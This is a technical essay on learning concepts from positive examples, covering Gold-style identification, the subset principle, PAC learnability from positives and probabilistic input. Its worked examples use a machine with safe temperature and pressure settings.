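Pairs are not always better than positive examples alone. Suppose the safe pressures are 4 to 11 and the safe temperatures are either 6 to 15 or 7 to 16. The adversary can pair each setting at temperature 6 with the setting at temperature 16 and the same pressure, and pair every setting the two rectangles share with (20,20). Each pair has exactly one safe member under both hypotheses, so the learner can't distinguish the hypotheses from these pairs, even without errors, although a single safe run at temperature 6 would be enough. Li and colleagues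 prove that without errors, every class identifiable from pairs is also identifiable from a text, provided no concept in the class is empty or contains everything.

To withstand k wrong pairs, a class needs stronger tell-tales, such that every smaller concept lacks at least 2k + 1 of the tell-tale's items. If a smaller concept lacks fewer, the adversary can treat up to k of the missing items as errors under the smaller concept and up to k as errors under the larger one. If the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, no learner can tell any two concepts apart. The adversary almost always repeats one pair that fits both concepts, and uses its rare permitted errors to present the pairs that each concept still requires.

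## The subset principle and the habit of guessing the smallest concept

A learner that waits for a concept's whole tell-tale before guessing it obeys the subset principle, which says never to guess a concept when a smaller one also fits the examples. "Smaller" here means contained in the other concept, so a concept with 13 items is smaller than one with 19 only if the 19 include all 13.

The idea goes back to Angluin's 1980 work on tell-tales. Linguists, including Robert Berwick in 1985 and Kenneth Wexler and Rita Manzini in 1987, later proposed the rule to explain how children avoid overgeneralizing. Wexler and Manzini applied it to words such as "himself". In "John thinks that Bill admires himself", "himself" can only mean Bill, but in the corresponding Japanese sentence *zibun* can mean either man. The Japanese rule allows every reading that the English rule allows, and more. A child learning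 Japanese can start with the narrower rule, because they will eventually hear a sentence that requires the wider one, but a child learning English who starts with the wider rule will never hear a sentence that contradicts it.

In general, when the learner follows the rule, no concept in the class smaller than the learner's guess fits the examples. The target does fit them, so it cannot lie strictly inside the guess. A wrong guess must therefore lack some item of the target, and that item will eventually appear in the text, where it can correct the error.

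### The smallest rectangle

For the machine whose safe settings form a rectangle, the learner guesses the smallest rectangle that contains every safe run so far. The true rectangle covers temperatures 6 to 15 and pressures 4 to 11.

| Safe run | Guess: temperatures | Guess: pressures | Settings allowed | Safe settings still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7,5) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 79 |
| (9,8) | 7–9 | 5–8 | 12 | 68 |
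| (14,10) | 7–14 | 5–10 | 48 | 32 |
| (10,7) | 7–14 | 5–10 | 48 | 32 |
| (6,9) | 6–14 | 5–10 | 54 | 26 |
| (12,4) | 6–14 | 4–10 | 63 | 17 |
| (15,8) | 6–15 | 4–10 | 70 | 10 |
| (8,11) | 6–15 | 4–11 | 80 | 0 |

The guess never includes an unsafe setting. It grows only when a run falls outside it, and it is correct once the runs have touched all four sides of the true rectangle.

Gordon Plotkin developed the same idea for logical formulas in his thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference* (1971). The least general generalization of two expressions keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ, using the same variable wherever the same pair of terms recurs. The least general generalization of carry(robot, cup, table) and carry(robot, book, table) is carry(robot, X, table). For moves(hall, hall) and moves(kitchen, kitchen), it is moves(X, X), which is narrower than moves(X,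 Y). Plotkin proved that any two clauses (logical rules of a standard form) have a least general generalization if the learner has no background knowledge, but they may not have one if it does.

Mitchell (1997) describes the corresponding procedure for lists of features, Find-S, in *Machine Learning*. His example is learning on which days someone enjoys a sport. Find-S starts with the hypothesis that no day qualifies. If the first positive day is sunny and warm, with high humidity, strong wind, cool water and an unchanging forecast, the hypothesis becomes exactly that description. If the second positive day differs only in having light wind and warm water, Find-S drops the conditions on wind and water and keeps the other four. It ignores negative examples.

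### The boundary that positive examples leave in place

Find-S tracks only the specific boundary, the smallest concepts that fit. Mitchell's second procedure, candidate elimination, also tracks the general boundary. When a positive example falls outside a concept on the specific boundary, the procedure enlarges that concept as little as possible. When a negative example falls inside a concept on the general boundary, the procedure shrinks that concept as little as possible. It deletes any contradicted concept on either boundary that it cannot repair in this way.

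A positive example can therefore remove a concept from the general boundary, but only after a negative example has added one that it can rule out. If an unsafe run at (15,12) follows the first three safe runs in the table, the two largest rectangles that fit are temperatures up to 14 at any pressure and pressures up to 11 at any temperature. A safe run at (15,8) then rules out the first. The learner can now infer that no pressure above 11 is safe, which it could not have inferred from either run alone.

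With both boundaries, a learner can sort settings into those that every remaining concept allows, those that none allows, and those that only some allow. With safe runs alone, the second group is always empty, because the rectangle of all 400 settings always fits. Under the subset principle, the learner treats settings in the third group as forbidden, although it has no evidence that any of them is unsafe.

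### Several smallest concepts, or none

Rectangles suit the rule because the overlap of two rectangles that both contain the examples is itself a rectangle, so there is always a single smallest one. Suppose instead that the safe settings may form up to two separate rectangles. After the runs at (7,5), (9,8) and (14,10), two concepts have no smaller rival:

- temperatures 7 to 9 with pressures 5 to 8, plus the single setting (14,10), which makes 13 settings
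- temperatures 9 to 14 with pressures 8 to 10, plus the single setting (7,5), which makes 19 settings

The rule permits either guess. If the learner chooses the set of 13 settings and the target is the set of 19, 10 of the settings it allows are unsafe. A safe run at (10,9) would expose the error, but an operator might try one of the unsafe settings first. Under the subset principle, an error can always be corrected later, but it may do harm in the meantime.

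Lange and colleagues describe a learner that avoids the choice by guessing the intersection of the candidate concepts that still fit. Here it would allow only the three observed settings, a set that is not a concept in the class. This learner identifies every class with finite thickness. It can fail on other identifiable classes, such as the one in which exactly one of infinitely many settings is forbidden. In that class, the intersection contains only the settings seen so far, so it never equals the target.

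That class also shows how little the subset principle may restrict a learner. No concept in it contains another, so the principle permits any guess that fits the examples. It permits the successful learner from the previous section, which guesses that the smallest unseen setting is forbidden. It also permits a learner that always guesses the setting just above the highest one seen. If setting 50 is forbidden, this second learner will keep changing its guess forever. Both learners' guesses allow nearly every setting from the start.

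In other classes, there may be no smallest concept that fits the examples. Suppose the safe settings are 0 and everything from some threshold up. After a safe run at 0, every threshold fits, and a higher threshold always gives a smaller concept, so the rule permits no guess until there is a safe run at another setting. If that setting is 12, the smallest concept that fits is "0 and everything from 12 up".

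If the target belongs to an identifiable class, such a gap is temporary, because once the target's tell-tale has appeared, no smaller concept fits. Mukouchi (1993), in *Inductive Inference of an Approximate Concept from Positive Data*, considers targets outside the class, as when a scientist searches for an unknown law with an incomplete list of candidates. He asks the learner to settle on a minimal concept, meaning one that contains the target when no smaller concept in the class does. He proves that a program can do this if the class meets two conditions:

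- There is no endless sequence of examples in which each new example refutes some concept that fitted all the earlier ones.
- Every finite set of examples has only finitely many minimal concepts, and every concept that fits the examples contains one of them.

Any finite class meets both conditions, but a minimal concept may still include unsafe items. Suppose the machine's safe settings fill the usual rectangle except for one corner, where temperatures of 14 or 15 combine with pressures of 4 or 5. The smallest rectangle around the 76 safe settings contains all 80, including the four unsafe ones, and no safe run will lead the learner to exclude them. The three runs in the example already make the learner allow one of those four, (14,5).

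Mukouchi also shows that tell-tales are no longer reliable in this situation. The opposite corners (6,4) and (15,11) are a tell-tale for the full rectangle, and so are (6,11) and (15,4). With the corner cut away, a learner waiting for the first pair will see it and guess the rectangle, but one waiting for the second pair never will, because (15,4) is unsafe.

### When a program cannot tell which concept is smaller

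To follow the rule, a program must determine which concepts lie inside which others. No program can do this for every pair of context-free grammars. A result reported by Lange and colleagues shows that this difficulty also affects what programs can learn. They call a learner conservative if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. A conservative learner that identifies a class never overgeneralizes, because it could never abandon a guess that was too large.

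Some classes are identifiable by a program but not by a conservative one. Lange and colleagues give an example in which each item is in effect a pair (k, z), where k is the number of a computer program and z is a whole number. For every k, the class contains the full set of pairs (k, 0), (k, 1), (k, 2) and so on. If program k halts after h steps when given its own number as input, the class also contains the finite sets in which z stops at 1, at 2, and so on up to h.

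A learner can identify this class by starting with the full set as its guess and running program k a little longer after each example. If the program halts, the learner finds out that the finite sets exist and switches to the smallest one that fits the examples. Its first guess may be too large, and it corrects that guess through a computation rather than from an example.

A conservative learner cannot do this. Suppose it sees (k, 0) up to (k, n) and guesses a set containing these and (k, n+1). If program k halted after n steps or more, the class would contain the set that stops at n, and the guess would be too large for that target. Since the learner never overgeneralizes, program k must halt in fewer than n steps or not at all, and running it for n steps would show which. A conservative learner for this class would therefore let us decide which programs halt on their own number, which is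 impossible by Turing's halting theorem.

This limitation applies only to programs. An ideal learner can always wait for the tell-tale, so it loses nothing by obeying the rule. A program can obey the rule too if it has a procedure that lists each tell-tale and stops when the list is complete.

### Learners that forget their examples

Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas (2005), in *The Subset Principle in Syntax*, raise a different objection. They consider a child who hears one sentence at a time and remembers only its current grammar, not earlier sentences. When a new sentence shows that this grammar is wrong, the child must choose another based on that sentence alone, so the subset principle requires the smallest language that contains it. The child must then give up any correctly learned constructions that the new sentence does not support. Fodor and Sakas call this retrenchment.

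A child who keeps the old grammar and only adds to it can end up with one that allows too much, as the class of up to two rectangles shows. Suppose the target is the set of 19 settings and the learner has guessed the set of 13. It then sees a safe run at (10,9). If it only ever enlarges its guess, it can end up with 29 settings, 10 of them unsafe, and no safe run will correct it. If it starts again from (10,9) alone, it allows one setting, and the next safe run elsewhere will make it start again. A learner that remembers all its runs can move from the 13 settings to the 19.

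The obvious remedy is to store past examples, though a child could hardly remember every sentence. Fodor and Sakas also consider a learner that remembers which grammars it has rejected. It orders the grammars by containment, chooses only from the smallest ones left, and deletes each one that fails. It keeps making progress because it never returns to a rejected grammar. But 30 yes-or-no choices define more than a billion grammars, and the learner must know in advance which grammars contain which others.

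Another remedy is to start each choice at the value that gives the smaller language and change it only when a sentence requires it. This works if the choices are independent, but can fail if the setting of one choice affects which value of another gives the smaller language. A learner could also change its grammar only in response to sentences that have a single possible analysis. It would never have to take back what it learned from them, though it might wait a long time for such sentences.

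Lange and colleagues describe a learner that, for some classes of concepts, doesn't need to store examples. If only finitely many concepts contain any given item, and a program can list them all, the learner lists the concepts that contain its first example and deletes those that later examples contradict. Its guess is the intersection of the remaining concepts. For the machine, a run at (7,5) leaves 7,840 rectangles on the list, and the runs at (9,8) and (14,10) reduce it to 2,695. This learner forgets the examples but keeps their effect in its list. The objection is therefore strongest against learners with little memory of any kind, such as Fodor and Sakas's child, and doesn't apply to a robot that can store its demonstrations.

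### The price of caution

The main drawback of guessing the smallest concept is that a system learning from safe demonstrations is too cautious. If the safe settings are known to form a rectangle, demonstrations on its four sides are enough to fix this, but if any set of settings might be the safe one, the learner refuses each safe setting until someone demonstrates it.

Demonstrators may never cover the whole safe set, because careful operators tend to keep away from the limits. If they stay within temperatures 8 to 13 and pressures 5 to 10, the learner will never allow more than 36 settings, however many runs it sees. Overcaution can also be dangerous. A car trained only on demonstrations of ordinary driving may treat an emergency stop as forbidden.

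Unsafe demonstrations do not always help with this. In the rectangle class they never enlarge the smallest rectangle, so they help only a learner that is willing to guess a larger one. They can help more when there are several smallest concepts. With up to two rectangles and the same three safe runs, the learner can be sure of only three settings. An unsafe run at (7,6) rules out any rectangle that contains (7,5) and either of the other two safe runs. One rectangle must then contain both (9,8) and (14,10), so the number of settings the learner knows to be safe rises from 3 to 19.

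## How many positive examples are enough for approximate learning

Approximate, or PAC, learning allows an overcautious learner to reject some positive examples if this is rare in practice, but the number of examples it needs must have a limit set in advance. Rectangles require a modest number. For some classes that look simpler than rectangles, no number of positive examples is enough.

### The model

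An unknown probability distribution D describes how often each item comes up. For the machine, D covers every setting that operators try, safe or unsafe. The target is a concept K in the hypothesis class. The learner sees n independent draws from the safe part of D and outputs a guess G. Its error counts both kinds of mistake:

error(G) = D(G \ K) + D(K \ G)

The first term is the share of all runs that G wrongly allows, and the second is the share that it wrongly forbids. A class is learnable from positive examples if, for every ε and δ, there is an n such that some learner with n examples has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the definition Ben-David and colleagues use, n may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the target or on D.

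This last requirement is severe because the learner must succeed however D spreads over the unsafe settings, and safe runs provide no information about how it does so.

### Why 176 safe runs are enough for a rectangle

Suppose the learner outputs the closure, which for rectangles is the smallest rectangle containing the examples. This guess lies inside the target, so the first term of the error is zero no matter which unsafe settings the operators try. Errors occur only in the part of the target that the guess leaves out.

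We can mark off a strip along the left side of the target, starting with the lowest safe temperature and adding higher ones until the strip contains at least ε/4 of the safe runs. If an example falls in this strip, the guess omits less than ε/4 of the safe runs on that side. The same is true of similar strips along the other three sides, so if every strip contains an example, the guess omits less than ε of the safe runs in total.

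A single safe run misses a given strip with probability at most 1 − ε/4, so n independent runs all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn/4). The chance that the runs miss at least one of the four strips is therefore at most 4e^(−εn/4). This is no more than δ if

n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the right-hand side is 40 × ln 80, or about 175.3, so 176 safe runs are enough.

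This formula does not depend on the number of settings, so the same 176 runs are enough for a machine with four million settings or with dials that turn continuously. The number of runs grows with the number of dials, because each dial adds two sides. With ten dials, the same argument gives 1,199 runs.

Most distributions require fewer examples than this figure. If the machine's 80 safe settings are all equally common, 38 runs will include at least one setting on each of the four sides of the true rectangle with probability above 95 percent, and the learner then identifies the rectangle exactly.

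The guarantee that the learner will rarely refuse safe runs holds only if operators keep the habits that produced the examples. The careful operators of the previous section use only 36 of the safe settings, so the learner can refuse the other 44 and still count as successful, because those settings have probability zero. If a new operator starts working near the limits, the learner may refuse most of their runs. It still won't allow an unsafe run, because that part of the guarantee doesn't depend on D.

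### The intersection criterion

In ordinary PAC learning, which uses both positive and negative examples, the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable. A class shatters a set of items if, for every subset of them, some concept contains all of that subset and none of the other items. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Rectangles shatter the four settings (10,4), (10,11), (6,8) and (15,8), because the smallest rectangle around any subset of these leaves out the others. They cannot shatter any five settings, because at most four of the five are needed to supply the lowest and highest temperature and pressure, and a rectangle that contains those also contains the rest. So the VC dimension of rectangles is 4.

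A class H of concepts is learnable from labeled examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. It is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when a larger class, H∩, has finite VC dimension, where H∩ consists of all finite intersections of concepts in H. Ben-David and colleagues credit the second result to Mihály Geréb-Graus's 1989 thesis. That result holds for improper learners, which may output a set that is not itself a concept in H.

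The learner that achieves this outputs the closure, as in the rectangle case. Its guess never includes a negative item, and if H∩ has finite VC dimension, the guess soon contains most of the target. Rectangles meet this condition because the intersection of two rectangles is either a rectangle or empty, so intersecting them does not raise the VC dimension.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, give an easier way to apply the criterion, using a 2024 result by Steve Hanneke about what he called the one-centered star number. This is the largest number k for which there are k items such that one concept contains all of them and, for each item, another concept leaves out that item but contains the other k − 1. It equals the VC dimension of the intersections. Intersecting several of the concepts that each leave out one item leaves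 out any chosen combination of items, so one need only check how many items the class can leave out one at a time.

### Two simple classes that fail

In the class where at most one setting is forbidden, no concept leaves out two settings, so the class cannot shatter a pair and its VC dimension is 1. But a concept can leave out any single setting, so the star number is infinite when there are infinitely many settings.

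To see how a learner fails, suppose an adversary picks 1,000 settings and forbids one of them at random. Operators choose the forbidden setting half the time and divide their other runs equally among the remaining 999. The learner sees 100 safe runs and must keep its error to at most 0.1. At least 900 settings have not appeared, and each is equally likely to be the forbidden one.

If the learner allows the forbidden setting, its error is at least 0.5. It can forbid some of the settings it hasn't seen, but each safe setting it forbids makes it wrong on about 0.05 percent of all runs, so it can forbid no more than 200 without exceeding the allowed error. The probability that the forbidden setting is among those 200 is at most 200/900, so the learner fails more than three-quarters of the time. Additional safe runs do not change this, because the adversary can start with more settings.

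Halfspaces in the plane fail for the same reason, even though their VC dimension is only 3. A halfspace is everything on one side of a straight line, as when a setting is safe if a weighted sum of temperature and pressure stays below a limit. If 1,000 points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so the adversary can use the same strategy with the same numbers. The closure of a sample is its convex hull, and the intersections of halfspaces include every convex polygon.

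This limits how useful the hull is for the safe policies that Lindner and colleagues studied. If there are at least two features and the designers don't know how the constraints weight them, no fixed number of random demonstrations ensures that the hull covers most of what safe demonstrators do. If the designers know the weights and only one limit is missing, each possible safe set lies inside the next. Then 29 safe demonstrations are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95 percent probability, because the learner needs only one example in the outermost tenth of the safe runs, and the chance that all 29 miss it is 0.9^29, which is below 0.05.

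In Gold's theorem, every learner fails on such a chain, but a PAC learner that guesses "everything up to the highest setting seen" needs only 29 examples, since it may miss a few rare high settings. The reverse holds for the class where exactly one of infinitely many settings is forbidden. That class is identifiable from text, but every PAC learner fails on it against the adversary above. So neither standard is a weaker version of the other.

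### Who proved what, and the sample sizes

Balas Natarajan began this line of work in 1987 by characterizing the classes that a proper learner can learn. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, point out that he also required the learner to make no false positives. Geréb-Graus studied improper learners that may make both false positives and false negatives. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, and Jyrki Kivinen (1995) studied improper learners under Natarajan's ban on false positives. The ban does not change which classes improper learners can learn, because the closure contains no negative items.

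Kivinen also established sharp sample sizes. If v is the VC dimension of the intersections, then up to logarithmic factors

(1/ε)(v + log(1/δ))

examples are enough, a bound that Hanneke and colleagues also give. It makes the difference between the two running examples concrete. For rectangles v is 4, however many settings there are. For the class with at most one forbidden setting on a machine with 400 settings, v is 400. This class is learnable because the machine is finite, but the learner has to see most of the settings. Even if all the safe settings are equally common, the closure learner needs about 920 safe runs before it allows 90 percent of them.

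### Learners that must name a concept from the class

A proper learner must output a concept from the hypothesis class. Designers may require this because a controller accepts only settings of a certain form, or because they know the target's structure and want the guess to share it. In ordinary PAC learning, the requirement is no obstacle because any concept in the class that fits the labels is an adequate guess.

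With positive examples alone, a proper learner can fail even when the class has only two concepts. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with three items, 0, 1 and 2, where the target is either {0,1} or {0,2}. Suppose half of all draws are item 0 and the other half are the item outside the target. The learner then sees only 0. An improper learner can output {0} and make no errors. A proper learner must output one of the two concepts and has no evidence about which is the target, so even if it chooses at random, its error is 0.5 half the time.

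A proper learner does better when it has more settings to guess from. Suppose the safe settings are 1 and exactly one other, a, which may be any whole number from 2 up. If the learner has seen only setting 1, the closure is {1}, which isn't a concept in the class, so the learner must again add a setting it knows nothing about. It can pick that setting at random from 800 possibilities. Each unsafe setting then has at most a 1 in 800 chance of being in the guess, so on average the guess wrongly allows at most 1/800 of the runs, whichever unsafe settings the operators favor.

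Ben-David and colleagues call the general property uniform exterior separability. A class has it if for every η > 0 there is a number M with the following property. For every finite, non-empty set S of items that fits some concept, there are M concepts in the class, possibly with repeats, such that

- every one of the M concepts contains S, and
- every item outside the closure of S belongs to at most a share η of them.

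M may depend on η but not on S. In the example above, the list {1,2}, {1,3}, ..., {1,801} works for η = 1/800 when S is {1}. The class containing only {0,1} and {0,2} lacks the property, because in any list of these two concepts, item 1 or item 2 belongs to at least half of the entries.

They prove that a class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it has this property and finite VC dimension. The learner finds the list for the examples it has seen and picks a concept from it at random. Finite VC dimension ensures that, after enough examples, no concept on the list omits much of the target. The list also limits false positives, because every unsafe item lies outside the closure and is in the guess with probability at most η. With η = εδ/4, the share of runs that the guess wrongly allows exceeds ε/2 with probability at most δ/2. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability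 of 0.05, η is 1/800, which is why the list above had 800 entries. In that class, 72 examples are enough to control the other half of the error, the chance that the learner has missed a when a is common.

The converse starts from any successful proper learner, given random examples from a set S. For any item x outside the closure, some concept contains S but not x. That concept could be the target, and D might put half its weight on x. The examples do not depend on x, so the learner can succeed only if, for each such x, its output rarely contains x. Its outputs therefore have the required spread, and finite VC dimension lets us replace them with a list whose length does not depend on S.

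Having infinitely many alternatives does not guarantee such a list. Suppose the safe settings are 0 and everything from some threshold up. A learner that has seen only 0 must choose a threshold, and however it randomizes, it will nearly always choose one below some high enough setting N. An adversary can set the true threshold just above N and have operators use N half the time. An improper learner avoids this problem because it can output {0} until it sees another setting. A proper learner that has seen only 0 after n runs can guess the threshold n. Its error then tends to zero for any fixed target and distribution, but no single number of runs is enough for all of them.

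### Natarajan's conjecture

Natarajan proved that a proper learner that must make no false positives can succeed only if every closure is itself a concept in the class. He conjectured that the same classes would remain the only learnable ones if some false positives were allowed.

Ben-David and colleagues refute the conjecture with a class made up of {1}, {2} and every set {1,2,i} with i at least 3. After the learner has seen both 1 and 2, the closure is {1,2}, which is not in the class. The learner can add a random i from a long list, which keeps its expected error from false positives small.

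For this class, the learner doesn't need a source of random numbers. It can use the number of times 1 appeared in its examples as i. If 1 and 2 are equally common and there are 10,000 examples, no count has a probability above 0.8 percent, so an adversary cannot predict which i the learner will add. If 1 is very rare, though, the count is predictable, and the learner has to output {2}, leaving out a setting that it has seen to be safe. A deterministic learner that always includes every example fails on this class.

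Natarajan's condition applies again if the learner may not change a guess that still fits the examples. Ben-David and colleagues call such a learner stable, which is essentially what the previous section called conservative. They show that a stable proper learner exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite and every closure is in the class.

In a safety application, the random choice has the drawback of allowing an item for which the learner has no evidence, relying on that item being unimportant on average. The closure is preferable if an improper guess is acceptable, since it allows nothing unsafe, although it omits at least as much.

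### A question that set theory leaves open

Without random choice, a proper learner also needs the closure of every single item to be a concept in the class. If an item fails this third condition, an adversary can make it the only safe one that ever appears, and the examples then contain no variation for the learner to use. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, show that the three conditions are enough on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, which includes all finite and countable domains. The infinite sizes begin with ℵ_0, the size of the whole numbers, followed by ℵ_1, ℵ_2 and so on, and ℵ_ω is the first size beyond all of these. On a domain of size ℵ_ω, they describe a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner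 exists. A randomized learner for it provably exists. The difficult concepts each consist of a huge set A plus one of countably many markers, and the learner has to vary the marker from sample to sample so that an adversary cannot predict it. If A has size at least ℶ_ω, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem yields an infinite part of A on which the learner behaves predictably. The size ℶ_ω is larger than that of any set obtained from the real numbers by forming the set of all subsets finitely many times, and whether ℵ_ω is that large depends on axioms beyond ZFC. The result has no bearing on practical learning, because no machine has this many settings, but it rules out a general test for deterministic learners as simple as the VC dimension.

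### What labeled negatives change

If the learner gets random runs from all of D, each with a correct label, then finite VC dimension of the original class is enough. Intersections and uniform exterior separability no longer matter. The learner can output any concept in the class that fits all the labels, so it can be both proper and deterministic.

The class with at most one forbidden setting becomes easy to learn from labeled runs. The learner guesses that everything is allowed until it sees an unsafe run, which identifies the target. If the forbidden setting accounts for more than 10 percent of runs, 29 labeled runs include it with probability above 95 percent. If it accounts for 10 percent or less, the initial guess is wrong on at most 10 percent of runs, which is accurate enough. No number of safe runs alone could achieve this, even though the same operators produce the safe and unsafe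 runs. Halfspaces in the plane also become learnable, since their VC dimension is 3.

Negative examples are unnecessary for learning rectangles. The smallest-rectangle learner ignores them, and the bound of 176 also holds for labeled runs, even if only about 35 of those runs are safe.

Labels help with the hard classes because an unsafe setting that operators use often will also appear often in the examples. The guarantee is weak for rare settings, because PAC learning weighs mistakes by how often they occur, regardless of the harm they do. If operators choose the forbidden setting once in 1,000 runs and it destroys the machine, the guess "everything is allowed" has an error of only 0.001. The learner would need 2,995 labeled runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that setting, and any run that used it would destroy a machine.

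Other kinds of information besides labels can get a learner around the intersection criterion. Hanneke and colleagues show that halfspaces become learnable from positive examples if the learner may also ask about points of its choice. Lee and colleagues show that every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable from positive examples if the learner also has samples from a reference distribution that limits how much weight D can put on any region.

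## Random samples and the view that absence is informative

Gold's adversary can hold back a safe setting for a million steps because his model does not specify how often a safe setting should appear. Critics reply that nobody arranges the sentences a child hears, or the runs in a factory log, to mislead a learner. If examples come at random and the learner knows roughly how common each item should be, an item that should have appeared many times but never has is probably outside the concept.

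The texts that defeat learners in Gold's proof are also very unlikely to come from random draws. The adversary in the proof repeats setting 1 until the learner names {1}. If every setting is allowed and operators choose setting 1 half the time, the chance of 1,000 runs in a row at setting 1 is 1 in 2^1000. Johnson is right that noticing absences is not enough for a learner that must succeed on every text, but a learner that must succeed only with probability one may fail on texts that together have probability zero.

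### Deadlines for missing items

No learner can identify from text the class in which at most one of infinitely many settings is forbidden, but it becomes identifiable in this sense. Suppose the learner knows that operators choose setting n with probability 1/2^n when everything is allowed, and that when one setting is forbidden, the others keep their proportions.

The learner gives each setting n a deadline, the number of runs after which that setting, if allowed, would still be missing with probability at most 1/2^n. Setting 10 comes up about once in 1,024 runs, and its deadline is 7,095 runs. The learner checks only the settings whose deadlines have passed. If any of them is missing, it names the smallest missing one as forbidden. Otherwise it guesses that everything is allowed.

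An allowed setting may fail to appear by its deadline, but the probabilities of this happening add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 over all the settings. So with probability one, only finitely many allowed settings miss their deadlines, and all of those eventually appear. From then on the learner's guess is correct and does not change. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* uses the same kind of deadline to prove a general result for lists of languages with known distributions.

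The learner may take a very long time to notice a rare forbidden setting. The deadline for setting 20 is about 14.5 million runs, and until then the learner allows that setting even if it is the forbidden one.

### Horning's probabilistic grammars

Horning (1969) proved the classic result of this kind in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*. A probabilistic grammar attaches a probability to each choice its rules allow, and so gives every string a probability. Horning's learner starts with a prior, which is the probability of each grammar before any examples arrive. It guesses the grammar with the largest product of its prior and the probability it gives the sample.

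One of his examples has ten strings, including b, aa, aba and bbaba, with 32 letters in total. One candidate grammar generates every string of a's and b's. Another generates only the strings with an even number of a's. Both fit the sample. The larger language has the shorter grammar, and Horning's prior makes it 256 times more probable at the start. But it has to spread its probability over more strings. It gives a string of k letters probability 1/4^k, while the smaller language gives each of its strings 1/3^k. Over 32 letters, this makes the sample about 10,000 times more probable under the smaller language, which ends up about 39 times more probable overall. (Horning, who rounded his logarithms, gives 44.)

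The prior affects how long this takes but not the eventual outcome. Here the smaller language becomes more probable than the larger one once the sample reaches 20 letters. If the prior had favored the larger language by a million to one, this would have taken 49 letters. Horning proves that any prior works in the limit, provided it gives every grammar a nonzero probability.

The learner scores each grammar by multiplying its prior by the probability it gives the sample. That probability is never above 1, so a grammar's score can't exceed its prior. Once the learner has found a grammar that fits, it can ignore every grammar whose prior is lower than the score of the one it found, which lets it search an infinite list. Horning shows that the probability of a wrong guess then falls below any chosen level as the sample grows. He judged random text to be about as powerful as a complete informant.

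He called the requirement that successive strings be independent draws from one distribution "the really strong condition", although he noted that stable relative frequencies would also be enough. The practical obstacle was computation, because the number of candidate grammars grows exponentially with complexity. Several hundred to a few thousand grammars are no more complex than the one for an even number of a's, and only about 20 of them fit the ten strings. His program could handle only very small grammars.

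### Angluin's two results

In 1988 Angluin separated the benefit of random order from the benefit of knowing the distribution. Her first result assumes a list of possible distributions and a program that can approximate, to any required accuracy, the probability each distribution assigns to any string. If the examples come from a distribution on the list, a learner can identify the language with probability one. The list can cover very rich classes, including all the context-free languages. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, notes that fixing the stochastic model makes every language whose strings a program can list identifiable.

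A learner can identify the target language from random positive examples by comparing frequencies. After n examples, it guesses the first distribution on its list whose probabilities all lie within n^(−1/4) of the observed frequencies. With probability one, the true distribution eventually stays within this margin, and every different distribution earlier on the list eventually stays outside it. A language larger than the target eventually fails the test because its distribution gives some probability to items that never appear. The learner can therefore use frequencies to reject a guess that is too large, which it cannot do with positive examples in an arbitrary order.

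Angluin's second result drops the list and allows any distribution that gives positive probability to every item in the target and zero probability to all other items. The learner must succeed with probability one for every such distribution. The classes it can identify are then exactly those identifiable from Gold's texts.

To see why, suppose some learner f succeeds under every such distribution. A second learner can use f to learn from any text, even one that an adversary has arranged:

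1. It makes a random sample from the text by tossing a coin until heads comes up. If that happens on toss k, it takes the k-th item of the text, and then it starts tossing again.
2. Every item in the target appears somewhere in the text, so each has a positive probability of being picked. On these draws, f must settle on the target with probability one.
3. The second learner can replace the coin with a calculation. After n items of text, it works out which concept f would most probably name after n draws from those items, and names that concept.

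The probability that f is correct after n draws tends to one. The probability that any of the n draws requires an item beyond the n-th is at most n/2^n, which tends to zero. The second learner is therefore correct from some point on, so the class was already identifiable from text.

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) cites a stronger version by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas. The class must be identifiable from text even if the probability of a wrong guess only has to tend to zero. For any class that is identifiable from text, some learner's probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of examples.

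The second result shows that randomness alone does not make absence informative. The learner with deadlines succeeded because it had correct information about how often operators used each setting. If operators use the higher settings far less often than the learner assumes, infinitely many allowed settings can fail to appear by their deadlines, and the learner will keep changing its guess forever. Anyone who cites Horning against Gold therefore has to defend an assumption about how often examples occur, as well as the assumption that they are drawn at random.

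That claim can be weaker than a full list of distributions. The learner in Kapur and Bilardi's *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992) needs only a way to compute a lower bound on each string's probability in each language. Another version works if the learner can rank the strings from most to least common, with ties allowed. Suppose setting 7, if allowed, must be at least as common as setting 12. If 12 has come up 20 times and 7 never has, the chance of this happening if 7 were allowed is less than one in a million. The learner can conclude that 7 is probably forbidden without knowing how common either setting is.

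### Prediction by simplicity

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi argued in 2007 that an ideal learner could acquire a language from positive examples by favoring simple explanations. Their learner considers every computable process that might be producing the examples. It uses a prior, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, that halves a process's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the process. It predicts the next item by averaging the processes' predictions, giving more weight to processes that are simple and fit the examples so far. The examples need not be independent, but some computable process must generate them.

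This learner can overgeneralize only by a limited amount. If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the learner gives that process a starting weight of about 1/2^K. The learner's loss on each item is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that item. Its total expected loss can exceed that of the true process by at most K bits. Each time the learner gives probability Δ to items that cannot come next, it adds at least Δ/ln 2 bits to this expected excess. The expected sum of the Δ's over an infinite sequence is therefore at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. For a process of 1,000 bits the limit is about 693, so over a million examples the expected average probability the learner gives to impossible items is below 0.0007.

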